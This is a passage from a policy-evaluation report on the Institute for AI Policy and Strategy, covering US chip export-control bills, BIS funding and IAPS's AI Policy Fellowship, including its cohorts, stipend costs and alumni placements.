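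Since then the Senate bill has been "held at the desk" in the House, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Leaders have agreed to add three other chip bills to the defence bill, but not this one. If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### More money for BIS

The administration asked Congress to raise BIS's budget from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to $313 million in fiscal 2026. Congress granted a 23 percent increase, according to IAPS's issue brief, which brings the budget to about $235 million. That is a little over a third of the requested rise.

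IAPS supported the increase but did not originate it. In its March 2025 submission, IAPS called for a "revitalized" BIS, a joint task force on smuggling and better intelligence sharing, without naming a budget. After the administration made its request, Aarne argued that Congress needed to approve it because better information about smuggling would be of little use if BIS couldn't act on it.

The same problem affects the reward programme, because more tips would mean more work for the same investigators. IAPS responds that insiders would bring better evidence, which would make cases quicker to investigate, and that BIS could spend some of the fines on following up leads. BIS also plans to hire more agents with its new money. But annual fines have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion since 2011, with a median of $29 million, so IAPS expects the programme to need a year or two to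 build up.

### Emergency experts and defenders' access to AI

Two of IAPS's 2025 proposals have little to do with chips. The first is a surge force of AI security experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. For example, responding to an attack that used AI to disable a power grid might require specialists the government doesn't employ, and hiring them and getting them security clearances can take months.

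Cara Labrador of IAPS suggested two remedies in the institute's reaction to the AI Action Plan. The government could keep a reserve corps of experts who already had security clearance, or it could expand the Intergovernmental Personnel Act so that agencies could borrow staff from for-profit companies. The second option would be faster to set up, but it raises the conflict-of-interest problem that critics saw in Horizon's fellowships. The problem would be more serious here because the lender could be an AI company with business before the agency.

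The Action Plan included a talent-exchange programme, which Labrador called a good start but not enough. IAPS had also proposed a council called REACT that could quickly bring experts together to assess sudden AI threats. The White House left REACT out of the Plan, and Christopher Covino, another IAPS researcher, repeated the request after the Plan appeared.

The second proposal is "differential access", which means controlling who can use the most powerful AI cyber tools so that defenders gain more than attackers. For example, a company with a model that is very good at finding software flaws could give it first to trusted security teams, who would find and repair flaws in their own systems before wider release. The company could also restrict the most dangerous functions to vetted users.

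Deciding whom to trust with early access is difficult. A large bank can prove its security team is competent more easily than a small hospital can, though the hospital may need the help more. Early access also helps little if defenders are slow to install patches, or if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

In its annual review, IAPS presented both proposals as research and did not claim that the government had adopted either.

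### Why Congress moved in 2026

Congress had strong reasons to act on chips in 2026 that were unrelated to IAPS. The committee voted on the Chip Security Act a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government reported that the case had given the bill new urgency.

IAPS also had many allies. FDD Action, which campaigns on national security, urged committee members to vote for the bill in its *Action Alert* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the reward bill, according to Rocco's report for the group, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In June, David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, urged the Senate Banking Committee to pass a package of chip bills. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking,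 Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) takes its figures on China's chip production from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, and its smuggling estimate from the research group Epoch AI.

The Nvidia scandal then made the bills much harder to oppose. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that consensus was growing on limiting chip exports. His statement followed allegations involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Huang resigned the same day, and Nvidia gave no reason. A week later, Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published details of applications by Nvidia and its rival AMD to sell AI chips to China. By 24 November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges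 to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that tighter controls might win a veto-proof majority.

Chip measures still faced some resistance. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued for leaving them out of the defence bill to avoid harming the US chip industry. A year earlier, Congress had dropped a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

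This time, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, his first public signal of support (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval that leaders needed to add three bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell range to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. This version of the Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

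The scandal probably explains much of why the kind of measure that Nvidia defeated in 2025 is likely to survive in 2026. It can't explain everything, because the Chip Security Act had cleared its House committee in March, and the AI Overwatch Act was in the Senate's defence bill by July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). IAPS and its allies had helped make sure a bill was ready when the politics changed, which is a real contribution but a much smaller one than causing the change.

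### Where policy went the other way

IAPS had less success with chip sales. It asked the government to restrict Nvidia's H20 a month before the administration halted exports of the chip, though the timing alone doesn't prove that IAPS influenced the decision. The halt lasted only three months, and in December the administration decided to license the H200.

IAPS had also asked the administration to revise the AI Diffusion Rule by giving countries a clear way to earn easier access to chips. Instead, the administration stopped enforcing the rule. Feith said this appeared to have left a loophole through which Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could buy Blackwell chips. BIS clarified on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

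Enforcement was weak in other ways. Feith said the Commerce Department was on course to add fewer companies to its trade blacklist in 2026 than in any year for a decade. After China threatened to retaliate, the administration also shelved a rule that would have extended the blacklist to companies majority-owned by listed companies.

In November, AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) relayed an Axios report that President Trump had approved action against suspected chip smugglers three times that year, but that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not carried it out. Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. If the Chip Security Act passes, his department will decide which checks chip companies must use and will have up to a year to require them.

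## Whom does the AI Policy Fellowship train, and where do they go?

IAPS's three-month AI Policy Fellowship trains people for careers in AI policy. Its first three cohorts had 69 fellows, from undergraduates to a former assistant director-general of UNESCO. Several have since found jobs at think tanks and companies that work on AI. It's hard to tell how much the fellowship helped them, because in 2025 IAPS accepted only about one applicant in 200, and many fellows already worked in the field.

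### How the programme works

The next round runs from 22 February to 14 May 2027. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes a selection process that began with a written application. Those who passed did a written task and a short recorded interview, and finalists had a live interview in November. IAPS planned to choose the fellows by early December. IAPS looks above all for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI, and doesn't require experience in technology or policy. According to Net Impact's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship*, IAPS asked applicants for the first cohort, in 2024, to spend no more than two hours on written answers, then assessed them mainly on those answers, with names removed.

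All fellows spend the first two weeks together in Washington, where they take classes on AI systems and policy, meet officials and researchers, and plan their projects. For the other ten weeks, fellows work in Washington, in London or remotely, each with a mentor. The mentor may be an IAPS researcher or an expert at another organisation, and has the final say on whether to take a fellow. Fellows also get weekly one-on-one coaching on their careers and project management, and IAPS researchers comment on their unfinished work. In the final week, fellows present their projects.

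The 2027 programme has two tracks. On the research track, a fellow agrees a question with a supervisor, does most of the analysis and writing, and aims to produce something publishable. The applied track suits people who would rather practise policy than write reports, such as a civil servant or an events organiser who wants to move into AI. Some earlier fellows have done applied work, such as running policy workshops or helping to assess grant applications. Opportunities for Africans, a site that reposted the 2026 call, also mentions a fellowship project to organise an international conference for 200 people.

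Most fellows join their supervisor's existing work, and IAPS accepts only a few independent proposals in each cohort. The fellowship therefore both trains newcomers and gives IAPS and its partners extra staff. Joining existing work is probably a good way to learn, but it makes IAPS's spending on training hard to separate from its spending on research.

### Growth and cost

IAPS planned ten places for 2024 and filled twelve. In 2025 it took 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants, or about 0.5 percent, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 fellows, and IAPS hopes to take up to 45 in 2027.

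| Cohort | Dates | Fellows | Stipend (fellow / senior fellow) | Estimated total stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 July to 11 October | 12 | $15,000 (one rate) | $180,000 |
| 2025 | 1 September to 21 November | 29 | $15,000 / $22,000 | $470,000 |
| 2026 | 1 June to 21 August | 28 | $15,000 / $22,000 | $490,000 |
| 2027 | 22 February to 14 May | Up to 45 | $18,000 / $24,000 | About $900,000 |

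The stipends for 2025 and 2026 come from copies of the calls for applicants, including Opportunities for Everyone's *AI Policy Fellowship 2025* and a notice at Rutgers University. The 2025 total assumes that 5 of the 29 fellows were senior, based on Longterm Wiki's automated check of IAPS's list. Twenty-four fellows at $15,000 and five senior fellows at $22,000 come to $470,000. Each misclassified fellow would change the total by only $7,000.

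That is about 8 percent of one year's share of the $11.5 million that Open Philanthropy granted in April 2025. The full cost of the programme must be considerably higher, because IAPS also pays for coordinators, office space, and travel and accommodation for the two weeks in Washington. Extensions may add more, since over half of the fellows in the most recent cohort stayed for another 4 to 12 weeks. If that was the 2026 cohort, and IAPS paid 15 of them at the usual rate for an average of eight more weeks, the extra stipends came to about $175,000.

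The 2027 estimate assumes that IAPS fills all 45 places with the same share of senior fellows as in 2026. It excludes an additional $3,000 for each fellow based in Washington or London. The 2025 grant is due to run out in about April 2027, before the 2027 cohort finishes, so IAPS will need savings or new money to cover the last few weeks.

These figures compare the stipends with the grant in size, but they can't show that Open Philanthropy's money paid for the stipends, because general support isn't tied to any one project. Good Ventures was slightly more specific about the smaller grant of April 2024, which it said was for staff salaries and other operating costs, "including researcher development", a phrase that could mean the fellowship, training for IAPS's own staff, or both.

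### From undergraduates to retired officials

In 2024 IAPS expected its strongest applicants to be in the early or middle part of their careers, but only some of the 2026 fellows were early-career. The 2026 cohort included Randy Chang, in his second year at the University of North Carolina, and two computer science students, Rocio Perales Valdes and Maximus Rafla. It also included Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on an AI ethics agreement that 194 countries adopted, and Kevin Cutright, a retired Army lieutenant colonel who taught philosophy at West Point. Another fellow, Yvette Bourcicot, had helped run personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians as a senior civilian official in the US Army.

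Ten of the 28 were senior fellows, twice as many as in the previous cohort. For them the fellowship is a way to add AI to an existing career rather than a first step into policy. A few months of study could be very useful to an official who already knows how government works. But a senior fellow who gets an influential job afterwards might well have got one anyway.

Some of the 2026 fellows were already working on AI policy. Ben Carroll handled national security policy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Jack He had helped set up the institute's Australian counterpart. Others had been through similar programmes. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat, had just finished a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation based in London, and Severin Field had completed one at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

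### What the first cohort did next

IAPS has published fuller results for 2024 than for any other year. After that year's programme ended, it summarised each of the twelve fellows' backgrounds, projects and next steps. Seven had found new posts related to AI policy or responsible AI.

Romeo Dean, a master's student at Harvard, worked with Christian Chung, a former US government foreign affairs analyst, on how well world powers could monitor each other's AI development. After his degree, Dean was due to join the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. He is now a researcher there and mentors newcomers, according to MATS's *AI Futures Project*.

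Tao Burga, a recent graduate of Brown University, studied controls built into AI chips and co-wrote a paper with CNAS on what they might be worth to US chip companies. He then became a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP). His IFP page now lists him as a technology fellow, with several reports on whether the US should sell advanced chips to China. He is the clearest example of a fellow who kept working on the subject he studied at IAPS.

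Vinay Hiremath, a software engineer, designed a way to audit how people use AI while protecting their privacy, and took a job at GovAI. Rida Fayyaz had managed engineering projects at companies such as Tesla and Apple. She classified safeguards for AI agents, then went to work on responsible AI at Microsoft.

The other three were hired by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, where they had done their fellowship projects. Amin Oueslati and Jonathan Schmidt had worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Tereza Zoumpalova had run a consultation of civil society groups before the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

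The remaining five mostly continued what they had been doing. Christopher Covino stayed at the US cybersecurity agency CISA and became a part-time adviser to IAPS, and Ulysse Richard stayed at the UN's disarmament office. Chung planned to combine his doctorate with another fellowship, at RAND. Sumaya Nur Adan continued her research with Oxford and IAPS, and later co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access. Jamie Bernardi planned to look for a role in UK AI policy.

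### Results for 2025 and 2026

Much less is public about the 2025 cohort, although it finished more than a year ago. Dave Banerjee was probably a member, since he is not on the lists for 2024 or 2026, but IAPS doesn't give his year. He wrote a report on how to keep AI systems free of tampering and hidden loyalties, and is now a researcher at IAPS. IAPS says former fellows have found full-time work at places including RAND, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Health Security. It doesn't give the number at each, so the list could cover most of the alumni or only a handful.

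It's too early to tell where the 2026 fellows will go. The cohort finished in late August, or in the autumn for those who extended, and so far IAPS has described their projects but not any later jobs. Field contributed to a forthcoming report on democratic oversight of AI and wrote about researchers' views on AI that improves itself. Bourcicot worked with The Future Society on putting state AI safety laws into practice.

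### Would they have got there anyway?

A placement shows that an employer wanted the fellow, but not whether the fellow would have found similar work without the fellowship. IAPS has published no comparison between fellows and similar people who didn't take part.

The severe selection makes this a bigger problem, because if IAPS can pick the best 29 of 5,600 applicants, it should expect them to do well even if the programme teaches them nothing. The pool may be weak for its size, since job sites repost the call widely and many people may apply without much interest in AI policy. But IAPS still chose from a very large number of people and favoured those who already understood its subjects.

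Several of the best-known alumni also had relevant experience before the fellowship. Dean had spent six months forecasting AI, with a focus on the chip industry, before he came to IAPS, according to IAPS's *Romeo Dean*. Burga had co-led Brown's AI safety group and helped teach a course on AI policy, according to IAPS's *Tao Burga*. Bernardi had co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI governance. Hiremath and Fayyaz are better evidence that the fellowship can change careers, because both came from engineering jobs and moved into AI governance soon afterwards. But they had chosen to apply, so they were probably already looking for a way into the field.

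The Future Society might have recruited its three hires without IAPS, in which case the fellowship mainly paid for their trial period. But an employer learns far more from three months of work than from an interview, and a small nonprofit may be unable to risk hiring an untested newcomer. If so, the fellowship got these people jobs they would not otherwise have had.

### How GovAI compares

GovAI runs a similar three-month fellowship on a larger scale. It hosted 81 fellows in 2025, up from 36 the year before, and received 18,000 applications, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The director's introduction to the report gives 74, but 81 fits better with the growth rates elsewhere in it. GovAI planned to host about 100 fellows in 2026 and to try an applied track of its own. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) shows that its summer fellowship in Washington ran from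 June to August, at the same time as IAPS's.

GovAI reports that about 60 percent of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are studying, in temporary roles or working in other fields. IAPS's figure is similar, at seven of its first twelve fellows, or 58 percent, but the two aren't really comparable, because IAPS described its fellows' plans within months of the programme and Burga's first post was non-resident. With only twelve people, one job more or fewer would also change the rate by eight percentage points.

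GovAI's figure is more useful because it includes alumni who didn't find such jobs, and GovAI has built a database to track alumni careers. But the figure also lacks a comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 60 percent would have entered the field anyway.

Adding up the two programmes' successes would also count some people twice. Bernardi and Duff held GovAI fellowships before joining IAPS, and Hiremath went from IAPS to a job at GovAI. Each organisation can fairly list such people as alumni, but they can't both take full credit for the same career.

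IAPS could get much better evidence by following the applicants who narrowly missed a place. Many of them must be almost as strong as the people it accepted, and IAPS already has their written tasks and interviews. Suppose that a year later 60 percent of fellows had jobs in AI policy, compared with 40 percent of the near-misses. With 29 people in each group, a gap that large would happen by chance about one time in eight. With 69 in each, the total for the first three cohorts, it would happen about one time in fifty.

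Some of the applicants who narrowly missed a place would join GovAI or another programme instead, which would shrink the gap between them and the fellows. Coefficient Giving, which also funds GovAI, would still find the result useful, because it would show what IAPS's fellowship adds to the training that the funder already supports elsewhere.
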